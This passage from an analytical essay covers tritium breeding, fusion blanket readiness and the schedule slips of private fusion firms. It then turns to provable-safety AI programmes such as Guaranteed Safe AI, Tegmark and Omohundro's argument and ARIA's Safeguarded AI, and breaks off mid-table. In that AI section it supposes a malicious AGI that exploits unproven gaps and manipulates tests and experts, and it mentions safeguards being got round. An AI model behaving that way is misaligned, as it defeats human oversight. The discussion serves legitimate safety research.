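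The nitrogen that spreads the heat also damages the armour, because its ions knock tungsten atoms off the surface much more effectively than hydrogen does. To limit this, operators would have to cool the plasma next to the armour until the heat load fell to about 5 MW per square metre, a quarter of the design limit. Sudden bursts from the plasma's edge can also deliver around 1,000 MW per square metre for about a millisecond, five times the level at which tungsten starts to be damaged.

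### The tritium budget

Each fusion reaction releases 17.6 MeV, so a plant producing one gigawatt of fusion power needs 3.5 × 10²⁰ reactions a second, or 1.1 × 10²⁸ a year. Each reaction uses one tritium nucleus weighing 5.0 × 10⁻²⁷ kg. The plant therefore burns about 56 kg of tritium a year to produce perhaps 400 MW of electricity, some of which it needs for its own operation.

The world's civil stock of tritium is a few tens of kilograms, mostly a by-product of heavy-water fission reactors. A stock of 30 kg would run the plant for little more than six months. Tritium also decays with a half-life of 12.3 years, so the stock loses about 5.5 per cent a year. No commercial fusion plant can run on purchased tritium, so each has to breed its own.

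The tritium breeding ratio is the number of tritium atoms the plant makes for each one it burns. A ratio of exactly one is too low, for reasons that follow from the change in the plant's stock over a year:

change in stock = (ratio − 1) × B − λI − L

B is the tritium burned in a year, I is the stock inside the plant, λ is the decay rate (0.056 per year) and L is what leaks away or gets stuck in the walls. A plant that only wants to keep its stock constant still has to replace λI and L. Fusion could not spread if every plant did just that, however, because new plants need tritium to start. Coleman's requirements for DEMO's fuel cycle include making enough to start another reactor. If the stock has to grow by G kilograms a year for this purpose, then

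required ratio = 1 + (λI + L + G)/B

The stock depends mainly on what fraction of the tritium burns as it passes through the plasma. Meschini (2024) presented a simple flow model in a seminar at Princeton. If only 2 per cent of the tritium burns, the plant has to inject fifty times as much as it burns, then pump out the rest, clean it and inject it again. For the 1 GW plant, that means handling 7.7 kg a day.

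The table shows three cases for this plant. All three assume that cleaning takes 12 hours, that the plant keeps a day's fuel in reserve in case the cleaning system fails, and that it must produce a second stock of the same size in five years. They also assume that nothing leaks and that the plant never stops.

| Share of injected tritium that burns | Stock needed | Required breeding ratio |
|---|---|---|
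| 0.5% | 46 kg | 1.21 |
| 2% | 11.5 kg | 1.05 |
| 10% | 2.3 kg | 1.01 |

In the first case, starting a single plant could take more than the whole civil stock of tritium. In the last case, that stock could start about a dozen plants.

Published designs cover a similar range. *Assessing the Risk of Proliferation via Fissile Material Breeding* (2024) cites required tritium breeding ratios of 1.012 to 1.113 for a compact tokamak. *Outlining Tritium Fuel Cycle Design and Modeling* (2025), from the stellarator company Thea Energy, gives 1.03 to 1.23, with starting stocks between 0.2 and 16 kg. The company says it relies on better technology to avoid the upper end. *MANTA* (2024), a pilot plant design, needs 440 grams of tritium to start and a ratio of at least 1.02. *MANTA* also notes that nobody has yet developed or tested a fully functioning tritium fuel cycle, so all these figures come from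 models.

### How a blanket breeds tritium

Lithium has two natural forms, and neutrons can make tritium from both:

neutron + lithium-6 → helium + tritium + 4.8 MeV

neutron + lithium-7 → helium + tritium + slower neutron − 2.5 MeV

Lithium-6 captures slow neutrons readily and produces most of the tritium, although it makes up only about 7.5 per cent of natural lithium. Each capture uses up a neutron, and each fusion reaction supplies only one. A perfect blanket that used only lithium-6 would therefore produce exactly one tritium atom for each one burned. A real blanket would produce fewer, because some neutrons escape through openings and the steel absorbs others.

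Designers make up the loss with a neutron multiplier, usually beryllium or lead. A fast neutron that hits one of these nuclei can knock out a second neutron and keep going. As an illustration, suppose that 15 of every 100 fusion neutrons miss the blanket. A multiplier might turn the other 85 into 130. If the steel and other materials absorbed 20 of those, 110 would be left to make tritium, a ratio of 1.10. Losing five more neutrons to thicker steel would halve the margin above 1.0.

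Neutrons would also damage the multiplier. According to Gilbert and colleagues, beryllium at the front of the wall would produce about 4,300 helium atoms per million atoms in a year at full power, thirty times as many as iron.

Physicists have long known that the margin is narrow. Abdou, Vold and colleagues (1986), in *Deuterium-Tritium Fuel Self-Sufficiency in Fusion Reactors*, found that the surplus tritium expected from breeding blankets was too small to cover the uncertainties. *The Future of Nuclear Energy* (2009) goes much further, and beyond what the evidence supports, by calling a self-sustaining tritium cycle "absolutely impossible". Neutron multipliers and lithium-7 can in principle push the breeding ratio above one, and the required ratio falls quickly as more of the fuel burns. But a calculated margin of a few per cent is weak evidence that a real blanket, with its pipes, gaps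 and ageing steel, would breed enough tritium.

### Where blanket development stands

As of late 2026, nobody has run a full breeding blanket in a fusion machine. *A Community Plan for Fusion Energy and Discovery Plasma Sciences* (2020), written by American fusion scientists, puts the technology at about level 1 to 2 on the usual nine-level readiness scale, where 1 is a basic principle and 9 is a system proven in operation.

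ITER is due to test several designs for tritium-breeding blankets in small modules set into its wall. These will be the first blankets exposed to a burning plasma, and under the 2012 European roadmap their results were to come before any decision to build DEMO, a demonstration power plant. But ITER is not scheduled to use deuterium-tritium fuel until 2039, and the modules will cover too little of the wall to supply the tritium it needs.

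Britain is trying to get results sooner by testing blankets without a plasma. Its £220 million LIBRTI programme will place test blankets next to a 14 MeV neutron source at Culham. World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems joins UKAEA's tritium blanket testing programme* (2026) reports that the American company building SPARC will supply the first test pieces. The company's chief scientist said the facility would allow it to demonstrate net tritium production, so that demonstration was still to come in July 2026.

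The most ambitious public plan is STEP, the British demonstration tokamak, due to start by 2040 on a former coal power station site at West Burton in Nottinghamshire. Unlike most earlier machines, it aims to address nearly the whole problem: generate more than 100 MW of net electricity, produce all the tritium it uses, qualify materials under fusion conditions and show a path to affordable costs.

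On 12 November 2026 the public company in charge of STEP invited bids for five engineering contracts worth up to £115 million in total. World Nuclear News' *Bids invited for construction of UK prototype fusion plant* (2026) lists £20 million for a partner to lead the breeding blanket and another £20 million for the fuel cycle. Work should start in April 2027 and last two years, with a possible extension to four. A four-year contract would leave about nine years to finish, install and commission a kind of blanket that nobody has operated. The contracts cover design and management, not construction of the whole system. Even so, the buildings consortium received £200 million for its first three years, five times as much as the blanket and fuel-cycle contracts combined.

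### Ways around the problem

Some physicists hope to reduce the need for tritium by fusing deuterium with itself, which would remove the need to breed fuel. But at a tokamak's temperatures, deuterium reacts with itself roughly a hundred times less readily than with tritium, which makes the plasma problem much harder. Deuterium reactions also still produce neutrons.

A smaller step is to use D-T fuel with less tritium in it. At a given density, the reaction rate is proportional to the deuterium share times the tritium share, so a mix with 10 per cent tritium gives only 36 per cent of the power of an equal mix. Aligning the spins of the nuclei could recover some of the lost power, since it can raise the reaction rate by up to half. *Simultaneous Enhancement of Tritium Burn Efficiency and Fusion Power* (2024) describes a calculated case in which fuel of this kind burned a fifteen times larger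 share of its tritium with no loss of power. *Tritium-Lean Fusion Power Plants with Asymmetric Deuterium-Tritium Transport and Pumping* (2024) adds that a plant with less tritium to clean could use slower and simpler equipment. If these calculations hold in a real machine, most of the start-up problem disappears, though the plant would still need to breed more tritium than it burns.

Another proposal is a liquid wall, in which a film of molten lithium or tin flows over the solid surface. The film has no crystal structure to damage, carries away heat and renews itself. It would help the divertor most. A thin film gives the steel behind it little protection because neutrons pass through it, and even a solid blanket needs about 25 cm to cut their number tenfold. Thick liquid layers could protect the structure, but liquid metal is difficult to pump through strong magnetic fields, and its vapour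 can cool the plasma.

Europe plans to accept the damage and replace the parts. DEMO would start with a blanket designed to withstand only 20 dpa, then swap it for a better one. The neutrons are far weaker behind the blanket, so the vacuum vessel would receive less than 2 dpa in thirty years at full power, and tests in fission reactors are good enough for it. Far fewer parts would therefore depend on missing data. Replacing the blanket would reduce running time, though, because robots would have to do the work in a radioactive vessel. Stork and colleagues assume that DEMO would run for 30 per cent of the time in its first phase, so a plant designed for 500 MW would average about 150 MW.

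Early fission plants also opened with incomplete data. Their designers made a standard allowance for embrittlement, but tests then showed that the embrittlement would be much worse, and operators began monitoring samples of the steel. The industry coped, but Stork and colleagues doubt that today's regulators would allow the same approach for parts that matter to safety. That is one more reason to keep those parts behind the blanket.

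### Postponed or insoluble

Defenders of fusion can fairly say that governments postponed these problems and that nobody has shown them to be insoluble. The cost of the IFMIF-DONES neutron source supports them, because a programme that could afford ITER could also have afforded this. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Green light for IFMIF-DONES*, the European Union's share of construction is €202 million, or 25 per cent. This implies a total of about €800 million, roughly 3 per cent of what Europe expects to spend on ITER.

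Postponing work on materials and tritium also means that nobody knows how hard those problems are. Over decades of plasma research, physicists discovered failed predictions and surprises, such as the extra heat losses under strong heating, only by building machines. Materials and blankets are clearly less explored and have had few such tests, so they may seem tractable partly because so few experiments have been done. It is too early to call them the harder half.

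Governments have begun to pay for that exploration through programmes such as LIBRTI and STEP. Feore reports that the European Commission's strategy of 2 December 2026 also includes two test facilities for the early 2030s, one for magnetic fusion and one for laser fusion, neither of which would generate electricity.

New funding will not eliminate the wait. Stork and colleagues estimate that advanced fission programmes need 10 to 15 years to take a material from first applied research to the threshold of use in a reactor. At that pace, a blanket technology at level 1 or 2 in 2020 would reach that point between 2030 and 2035. Fusion may take longer, because fission engineers could test their materials in reactors that already produced the right neutrons.

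## The case that private companies will end the pattern

Founders of private fusion companies often blame the long wait on governments' practice of building one enormous machine at a time, decades apart. In 2016, Science News reported that General Fusion and at least ten other ventures expected to succeed within ten years, and thought they could do it for hundreds of millions of dollars instead of tens of billions. Publicly funded researchers expected fusion plants to supply substantial power in the 2040s or 2050s. The decade is now over, and no company has sold fusion electricity.

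The companies' argument has improved since then. A small machine is quick to build, so engineers can test it, learn from it and start the next one while a large public project is still waiting for parts. Winters (2019) likened General Fusion's cycle of building, testing and revising to a software company's. But small plasmas lose heat quickly, which is why the conventional view, according to Physics World in 2016, was that ITER had to be big. The companies' answer is now new technology, above all a stronger kind of superconducting magnet, along with faster high-power switches and better computer models.

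### Why stronger magnets allow smaller machines

The power that a cubic metre of plasma produces depends very steeply on the magnetic field around it.

1. Fusion power per cubic metre is proportional to the density squared times the reactivity, which at reactor temperatures grows roughly as the square of the temperature. Power density therefore grows as the square of density times temperature, which is the square of the plasma's pressure.
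2. A magnetic field of strength B exerts a pressure proportional to B². The plasma's pressure can reach only a certain fraction of this, called β (beta), before the plasma becomes unstable.
3. Plasma pressure is therefore proportional to βB², and squaring it gives

power density ∝ β²B⁴

At the same β, doubling the field gives sixteen times the power density. A stronger field also makes the nuclei spiral more tightly, so heat leaks more slowly from a plasma of a given size.

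Niobium-tin, the material in ITER's strongest magnets, stops superconducting if the field is too strong, and ITER's field at the centre of the plasma will be 5.3 tesla. High-temperature superconductors, sold as thin coated tape, tolerate much stronger fields. Despite the name, fusion magnets made from the tape run at about 20 degrees above absolute zero. SPARC, which uses such magnets, has a top field of 12.2 tesla (Shankland 2026, *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*). That is 2.3 times ITER's field and would give about 28 times the power density at the same β.

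Stronger magnets make the plasma problem easier, but they also make the materials problem harder. At 20 tesla, the field pushes on the magnet's structure with a pressure of about 1,600 atmospheres. The reactor wall also takes more neutrons. If designers double the field and keep the total power the same, the plasma needs only a sixteenth of the volume. The wall then has less than a sixth of the area, so each square metre takes about six times as many neutrons.

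### Commonwealth Fusion Systems

Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which spun out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2018, is building SPARC in Devens, Massachusetts. The company expects SPARC to produce 50 to 100 MW of fusion power at a scientific gain above 10, according to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026). A commercial plant called ARC would follow in Virginia and generate about 400 MW of electricity.

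So far the company has tested magnets but not plasmas. A large prototype proved the main magnet design in 2021, reaching 20 tesla according to the website Mentat, and another prototype proved the pulsed magnets in 2024. By August 2026 engineers had tested 13 of the 18 main production magnets that SPARC needs and found them nearly identical. Shankland, who works for the company, quotes its chief scientist as saying that outside physicists had doubted only the magnets.

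The company also says it has room for error, and the arithmetic supports this. A gain of 10 requires four times the triple product of a gain of 1, so SPARC could fall short of its design by almost a factor of four and still exceed a gain of 1. According to the Lausanne model, SPARC's heating power would be slightly below the threshold for better confinement, but operators could run at full field without the better confinement, or lower the field, which also lowers the threshold.

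SPARC's dates have moved, though less than ITER's:

| Stated in | SPARC complete or running | Scientific gain above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Complete in 2025 | – |
| August 2025 | Turned on in 2026 | 2027 |
| January 2026 | First plasma in 2027 | – |
| July 2026 | Complete in early to mid 2027 | 2027 |

MIT gave the 2021 date when it announced the magnet test. Particle.news' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises $863 Million From Google, Nvidia and Others* reports the 2025 dates, and Fortune (2026) reports the January date. For July, Fusion Energy Base reports the construction date, and Marlin (2026), in *'It'll take more'*, summarises a news report that management still expected net energy by 2027.

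The completion date has slipped about two years in five years, a slip rate of 0.4. The date for first plasma slipped one year in the 15 months to late 2026, a rate of 0.8. The date for net energy has not changed since 2025, but this leaves the company months, rather than about a year, to get from first plasma to a gain above 1. In April 2026 its co-founder Brandon Sorbom promised only to get there "as fast as humanly possible". TFTR, the Princeton tokamak, took more than a decade to get from first plasma to high-power shots with deuterium-tritium fuel, although its team was not trying to do so right away.

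The company's own progress figures suggest a further short delay. SPARC was about 65 per cent complete in August 2025. *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round* (Trabish, 2026) reports that it was about 80 per cent complete a year later, a figure the company was already using in July 2026. At that rate of 15 percentage points in 11 months, the remaining 20 would take until about October 2027. These percentages are rough, and the last stage of assembly could go faster or slower than the rest.

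The target date for supplying electricity has hardly moved. In 2018 the project's founders spoke of fusion power on the grid within 15 years, or by 2033, and the company still says the early 2030s. This is weak evidence that the company will meet the target, because the date is still years away and SPARC's completion date also looked firm until it was close.

### Helion's machine

Scientific American's *Helion Energy wants to build fusion power on a start-up timeline* describes the straight machine that Helion uses instead of a tokamak. Magnetic pulses form a ring of plasma, like a spinning smoke ring, at each end. The rings' own currents supply much of the field that holds them together. The machine fires the rings at each other at up to 1.6 million km per hour, then compresses the merged plasma until it fuses. As the plasma expands, it pushes back on the magnetic field and drives a current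 in the surrounding coils. The electricity returns to the capacitors that powered the pulse, and the plant needs no steam turbine.

This could make net electricity possible at a very low gain. Suppose the capacitors put 100 units of energy into a pulse and the coils recover 95 per cent of the energy present at the end. Fusion then has to add only 5.3 units for the coils to return the full 100. If the coils recover 85 per cent, fusion has to add 17.6 units, more than three times as much. Scientific American gives both percentages as Helion's claims.

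The calculation also assumes that all the fusion energy stays in the plasma. With D-T fuel, neutrons carry away four fifths of it, which raises the fusion energy needed to 26 or 88 units. Helion therefore wants to burn deuterium with helium-3, a reaction that releases all its energy in charged particles. The fuel has to reach about 200 million degrees, and helium-3 is hard to obtain. A plant that got 50 MW from this reaction would burn about 2.7 kg of helium-3 a year. Tritium decays into helium-3, but supplying that much from decay alone would require nearly 50 kg of tritium, more than the world's civil stock. In its early years, a plant would have to make almost all its helium-3 directly, by fusing deuterium with itself.

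Helion's *Frequently asked questions* also puts β at close to 100 per cent in its plasmas and 5 per cent or less in a tokamak, and concludes that its machine at 10 tesla outperforms a tokamak at 44 tesla. That conclusion follows from the β²B⁴ rule, but it applies only while the plasma lasts. If a plasma burned for one millisecond in every second, its average power would be a thousandth of its peak.

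Trenta, the sixth of Helion's seven prototypes, reached about 100 million degrees and completed 10,000 high-power pulses, which a plant firing once a second would complete in under three hours. The seventh, Polaris, is 19 metres long and can store more than 50 MJ in its capacitors. In 2026 it exceeded 150 million degrees and became the first privately funded machine to run on D-T fuel. These are real results, but temperature is only one of the three factors in the triple product, and Helion publishes very little about how well its plasmas perform. Commonwealth, by contrast, announced five peer-reviewed papers on ARC's physics in June (Commonwealth Fusion Systems, 2026).

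### Helion's dates

Helion has promised results sooner than almost any other fusion company, and for longer:

| Stated in | Milestone | Date named | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | As much energy out as in | 2017 | Missed |
| 2015 | 50 MW pilot plant | 2019 | Missed |
| 2016 | Commercial power | 2022 | Missed |
| 2021 | Net electricity from Polaris | 2024 | Missed, then dropped |
| 2023 | First plant open | 2028 | Now "initial operations" in 2028 |
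| 2023 | 50 MW from that plant | 2029 | Now the end of 2030 |
| 2025 | Some electricity from Polaris | 2025 | Still a goal in September 2026 |

The investment firm Y Combinator describes the 2014 promise. The 2015 and 2016 promises are less certain because SNS's *HELION* (2025) takes them from a critic's list of old press reports. Helion's own announcement gives the 2021 date (Helion, 2021), and E&E News reported the hope for 2025.

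In 2014 Helion expected to break even in three years, and in 2021 it expected to produce net electricity in three years. The target date had slipped seven years in seven years, a slip rate of 1. Between 2015 and 2026, the target date for its 50 MW plant slipped from 2019 to the end of 2030, also a rate of about 1. Since the 2023 contract with Microsoft, the target date for full power has slipped only about one year in three and a half years, a rate of 0.3.

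Helion has a fair excuse for missing its earliest target dates, because nobody could have built a 50 MW plant with the $1.5 million that Y Combinator and another investor put in in 2014. The 2021 promise is harder to excuse, because Helion made it while raising $500 million to finish Polaris. Helion completed the machine only at the end of 2024, the year it was supposed to produce net electricity.

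The company then changed its goal for Polaris from "net electricity" to "electricity from fusion", according to Neuhauser (2026) in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*. A pulse that used 100 units of energy and returned 90 would now pass, provided some of the 90 came from fusion. Helion says it made the change because "net electricity" was poorly defined. People do draw the boundary for net electricity in different places, but the company could have defined its own and kept the target.

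Its wording about its first plant, Orion, has also become less specific. In December 2025 the website said that Orion would start producing electricity by 2028. The current page, *The world's first fusion power plant*, gives 2028 as the date for "initial operations" without defining the term. An executive said in the summer that the Microsoft contract requires the plant to be on the grid and operating by the end of 2028. Neuhauser could not establish whether this requirement includes supplying any electricity.

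### The dispute over Helion's physics

John Slough, a Helion co-founder who left in 2018, is the critic who knows the design best. He argues that firing the plasmas together so fast and then compressing them makes them lose their magnetic field before enough fusion can happen. David Kirtley, Helion's chief executive, replies that Slough relies on dated one-dimensional models and that most instabilities have no time to grow during a pulse. Slough also objects to Helion's choice of fuel because he believes D-T fuel offers 250 times the energy gain, according to Nuclear Engineering International, which adds that he has since published a rival design that uses it. Kirtley has a stake in the dispute, and the rival design may give Slough one too.

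Two physicists with no such history raised further objections in 2026. Karl Lackner of the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics and his colleagues examined Helion's assumption that the nuclei stay much hotter than the electrons. Helion needs the electrons to stay cool because hot electrons radiate energy without helping fusion. But collisions constantly pass heat to the electrons, and Lackner's group found that this makes the requirements much harder to meet. Timothée Nicolas, a French plasma physicist, calculated that a machine like Polaris probably could not produce enough fusion energy to cover its losses.

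Helion answers that each pulse is over before the temperatures even out, and that modern circuits recover far more energy than older estimates assumed. Both claims could be right, and measuring the electron temperature during a pulse and the energy in the capacitors before and after it would settle whether they are. Helion says it takes such measurements. Troy Carter, who directs fusion research at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, says direct recovery would be a real advantage if it works, but that the lack of published data makes the company's progress hard to judge. After twelve years of missed dates, outsiders have good reason to wait for published data.

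### General Fusion and Pacific Fusion

General Fusion, near Vancouver, plans to inject plasma into a cavity in liquid metal and then drive the metal inwards to compress the plasma. The metal would also absorb neutrons, which would address the wall problem. In 2021 the company announced a demonstration plant at Culham in England for 2025. By early 2023 the date had moved to 2027, a slip rate of more than one year per year. The company then focused on a smaller machine in Canada, which first compressed plasma with lithium in 2025.

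Pacific Fusion intends to crush small fuel targets with enormous electrical pulses, much as the MagLIF experiment does. POWER Magazine's *Pacific Fusion Says Pulsed-Power Prototype Hits Milestone at National Lab* (July 2026) reported progress on a prototype at Livermore, and in August the company broke ground on a test site in Albuquerque. It has aimed to release more fusion energy by 2030 than the whole machine stores, but one date is not enough to calculate a slip rate.

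### What investors are paying for

Missed dates have not discouraged investors. Fusion start-ups raised a record $3.8 billion in the first eight months of 2026, compared with $3.3 billion in all of 2025. Nuclear-news' *Nuclear fusion’s moment of truth* (2026) reproduces these figures, which the Financial Times published on 16 September using data from PitchBook. Commonwealth raised $1 billion of the 2026 money and Helion raised $465 million, together almost two fifths of the total. Commonwealth has now raised $4 billion overall, which it says is about 30 per cent of all the capital the industry has ever attracted.

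Investors can profit long before anyone sells electricity. Helion's June funding round valued the company at $15.5 billion, nearly three times its previous valuation, so earlier shareholders made a large paper gain from a company that had yet to show any electricity from fusion. They can turn such gains into cash by selling shares. Dina (2026), in *Fusion’s best-funded bet raised another $1bn*, reports that Commonwealth has hired the banker who took the vaccine maker Moderna public two years before it had a product on the market.

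Companies can also earn income from the technology itself. Commonwealth has a multiyear agreement to supply magnets to another fusion company, Realta, according to Nuclear News' *From SPARC to ARC* (2026). Pacific Fusion signed a memorandum with the NNSA, the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, which hopes to use the company's machine for stockpile research but has not yet committed any funds (NNSA, 2026). Heatmap News reports that Helion wants Congress to extend a tax credit for manufacturers.

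A rising share price is therefore weak evidence that a plant is near. Some arrangements tie money to results. Helion's 2021 investors offered another $1.7 billion if the company reached performance milestones, and the Microsoft contract includes penalties for failing to deliver. Commonwealth raised $1.8 billion only after its magnet worked. But a magnet test and a temperature record both concern the plasma, and companies receive the money tied to them before anyone has tested a blanket or a wall.

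### What a working prototype would leave open

Even if SPARC works, several senior scientists doubt that commercial power will follow quickly. Alain Becoulet, ITER's chief scientist, said that connecting a fusion plant to the grid "will never happen" in the next five to ten years. He expects experiments to produce substantial fusion power within a decade, but in bursts of perhaps 20 seconds, which no grid operator would buy. TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026) cites Mohamed Abdou of the University of California, Los Angeles, who said that a single failure inside the plasma chamber could shut a plant for months of repairs.

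Steven Cowley, who directs the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, is more hopeful. He is confident that a pilot plant could produce more electricity than it uses by the late 2030s, but thinks such plants will need about ten years of testing, which puts commercial power around mid-century. Carter also thinks a pilot plant in the 2030s is feasible. These scientists and Commonwealth are therefore not very far apart on when a first plant could run, but they disagree much more about whether it would be a commercial product.

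Commonwealth replies that it can develop ARC while it finishes SPARC, and it is putting all of its latest $1 billion into ARC. This saves time if neither design depends much on lessons from the other. But SPARC will not breed its own tritium, and the neutron source in Spain may not open until 2034. So if ARC runs in the early 2030s, it will probably be the first real test of its own blanket and walls.

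### Private and public slip rates

Commonwealth's long-run slip rate for SPARC is about 0.4, lower than that of any of the four public programmes compared here. Helion's is about 1, no better than the worst of them. The American target for a first plant slipped at a rate of about 1 between 1980 and 2021, as did ITER's first operation after 2006. The rate was about 0.7 for ignition at the National Ignition Facility and for the European materials data.

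Two companies are too few to show that private projects slip less. Even if both had slipped less than all four public programmes, chance would produce that ranking one time in fifteen, above the usual one-in-twenty threshold. The comparison also favours the companies, because companies that run out of money stop announcing target dates and drop out of the record.

Private companies' promises have the clear advantage of falling due sooner. Bhabha's 1955 forecast took twenty years to fail, while Helion's 2021 forecast took three. If SPARC's completion date keeps slipping by 0.4 years per year, the half-year or so remaining will become about ten months, which again points to the autumn of 2027. Helion's plant is four years from full power on the current schedule. At the company's recent slip rate of 0.3, that would become nearly six years, or late 2032, and at its long-run rate of 1, the plant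 would never reach full power.

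## What provable-safety and world-model programmes promise and have delivered

The AI safety agendas that people compare with fusion are young. They aim to show mathematically, before a powerful AI system acts, that its actions will stay within agreed limits. Two organisations have built programmes around this idea: the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), and LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025. ARIA's programme ends in late 2027, and LawZero plans to show its first working products the same year, so neither has reached its main deadline.

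### A model, a specification and a verifier

Developers mostly judge AI systems by testing them, which can reveal faults but can't show that none remain. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues note in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that users got round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. They argue that developers of dangerous systems should have to supply a safety guarantee. Their approach, which they call guaranteed safe AI, combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier produces a certificate, open to inspection, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

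The strongest certificate is a formal proof. Weaker ones put an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or give an estimate that gets closer to the truth as more computing power is used.

The paper grades each component on a scale. For world models, level 0 is no model, level 3 is a model that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 is a model proved consistent with the laws of physics. Level 5 also has no model, because the specification holds in every possible world. Specifications run from 0 to 7, where 7 would capture everything people want in every context. Verifiers run from 0 to 10, and a strong guarantee needs at least 8. The authors both define and advocate the approach, and they include most of the people who run or inspired the programmes described here.

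### What a proof covers

Suppose an AI system controls the inlet of a water tank whose level must never pass 10 metres. In the world model, the level changes each minute by the inflow u minus the outflow d:

next level = level + u − d

Customers decide the outflow d, so the model's only assumption about it is that it is never negative. The model also assumes that the gauge is accurate to within 0.1 metres and that the inlet valve works as commanded. The specification is that the level never exceeds 10. The AI may propose any inflow u, but a simple filter allows it only if the gauge reading plus u is at most 9.9. Otherwise the filter shuts the inlet for that minute. The proof takes four steps.

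1. The tank starts at or below 10 metres.
2. If the filter allows the inflow, the true level is at most the reading plus 0.1, so the next level is at most 9.9 + 0.1 = 10.
3. If the filter shuts the inlet, u is zero and the level cannot rise.
4. By repeating this argument minute after minute, the level never passes 10, whatever the AI proposes.

The AI here can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the proof depends only on the filter. On the paper's scales, the verifier is at level 10 because a person can read and check the proof, but the specification is only at level 3, the level for hand-written rules about limited properties.

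The proof covers nothing outside the model. If heavy rain falls into an open tank, the gauge sticks, or the valve jams open, the tank can overflow even if the mathematics is correct. The proof also doesn't cover anything the specification leaves out. An AI that keeps the inlet shut for ever satisfies the specification while the town runs out of water. The proof also applies only to a particular filter, so someone still has to check that the plant is running it.

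Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to discount a proof for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, the specification holds in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If the tank model has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong each minute, the guarantee over the 525,600 minutes in a year is only about 59 per cent. Raising it to 99.9 per cent would require an error rate of about one in 525 million. The actual chance of avoiding an overflow may be higher, since many errors in the model would not make the tank overflow. The error rate, ε, has to come from observation, so a mathematical guarantee about a physical system still depends partly on the kind of evidence that testing provides.

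The paper suggests two ways to limit the damage. Operators can watch for signs that the model is wrong and switch to a trusted backup controller. They can also certify the system for a short period and then check it again. At the same error rate, a one-day guarantee for the tank would be about 99.9 per cent, but the risk over a year would be unchanged unless somebody corrected the model during that time.

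### The argument that only proof will do

The boldest case for these methods is Tegmark and Omohundro's *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), which argues that proof is the only way to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most tasks. The argument begins with Gödel's completeness theorem, by which a statement has a proof if it is true in every situation the axioms allow. This is a different result from the 1931 theorems that defeated Hilbert's programme.

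1. A computer has a finite number of states. If a safety property of the computer has no proof, there must be some way to violate it.
2. A sufficiently powerful AGI may find that way, and if it is malicious, or works for someone who is, it will use it.
3. Test results and expert opinion are a poor defence, because such an AGI could manipulate both.
4. Safety therefore requires machines that act only when they have a valid proof.

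Tegmark and Omohundro want AI to write software that carries a proof that it meets its specification. Chips would not run software without such a proof, and DNA synthesisers and drones would check proofs before acting. People would keep control of the specification and the proof checker. Neural networks would discover new methods, but deployed machines would mostly run ordinary code that AI had extracted from the networks and verified. To suggest what this might be worth, Tegmark and Omohundro ask whether human survival justifies spending $1 trillion or $50 trillion.

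The first step of the argument is sound for a computer that somebody has described completely. It is weaker for a laboratory or a city, because the proof then concerns a description that may leave something out. Tegmark and Omohundro partly accept this, and one of the open problems they list is how to limit the error when engineers treat a physical device as a computation. They also recount that for 15 years the code preventing an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was eight zeros. They use the story to show that security is often poor, but it also shows what a proof can miss, because an intruder could have guessed the code even if engineers had proved that only the correct code would unlock the missiles.

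Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro admit that some parts of the plan in their 2023 paper, "Provably safe systems: the only path to controllable AGI", do not exist yet. One worry is that an AI may need to be an AGI before it can turn its own knowledge into code, which some researchers think would be too late. Their conclusion is also narrower than their title, stating that proof "may be the *only* guaranteed solution". A year later, both co-wrote a paper with Dalrymple and colleagues that recommends a portfolio of methods, including ordinary testing.

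### ARIA's programme in 2024

David "davidad" Dalrymple designed ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme and was its first director. His *Safeguarded AI* (2024) proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI-based safeguard that checks what an autonomous system would do in the real world and keeps it within agreed limits. Existing AI models would help experts write the world model and specification, search for proofs, and train a controller that was easy to verify. Human auditors would review every change to the model and specification, and a small verified program would check the proofs.

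Dalrymple planned three demonstrations to answer three objections from sceptics. The first objection was that nobody could formally specify safety in the real world, so one group would build a language and software for doing it. The second was that AI meeting such a specification would be uncompetitive, so another group would train a controller in simulation that beat uncertified ones. The third was that nobody would use the result, so a third group would put a safeguarded system into production. By the end of the programme, Dalrymple wanted a convincing demonstration in at least one narrow field, such as electricity grids or clinical trials, where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds.

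Dalrymple's larger hope was political. If the demonstrations succeeded, scientists around the world might agree that developers should use frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. Rival countries and companies would then have a reason to cooperate. Dalrymple set two conditions for this agreement. First, the programme would have to make superhuman AI safe to release in under 15 years, which was a requirement and not a forecast. Second, the safeguarded systems would have to earn more than 5 per cent of what unrestricted AI could earn in the meantime.

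ARIA funded 22 theory projects to develop the modelling language, along with early work on applications. One project, led from the University of Oxford (2025), aimed to give numerical guarantees for AI that manages business processes. A team from the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains.

### What ARIA changed, and why

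In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme, for which it had set aside £18 million, almost a third of the total. The money would have gone to a single non-profit, and applications were about to close. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that each of the last four or five frontier models had been more capable than he expected. He now thought ordinary commercial progress would soon supply many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop. More likely than not, he would also have chosen none of the applicants.

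ARIA then dropped the main round of applications to physical systems but let existing projects finish. It had wanted these applications to show a safer way to release powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk models openly available. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, replaced him as director.

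Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, published a new thesis in May 2026 that confirmed the changes:

| | 2024 plan | May 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|
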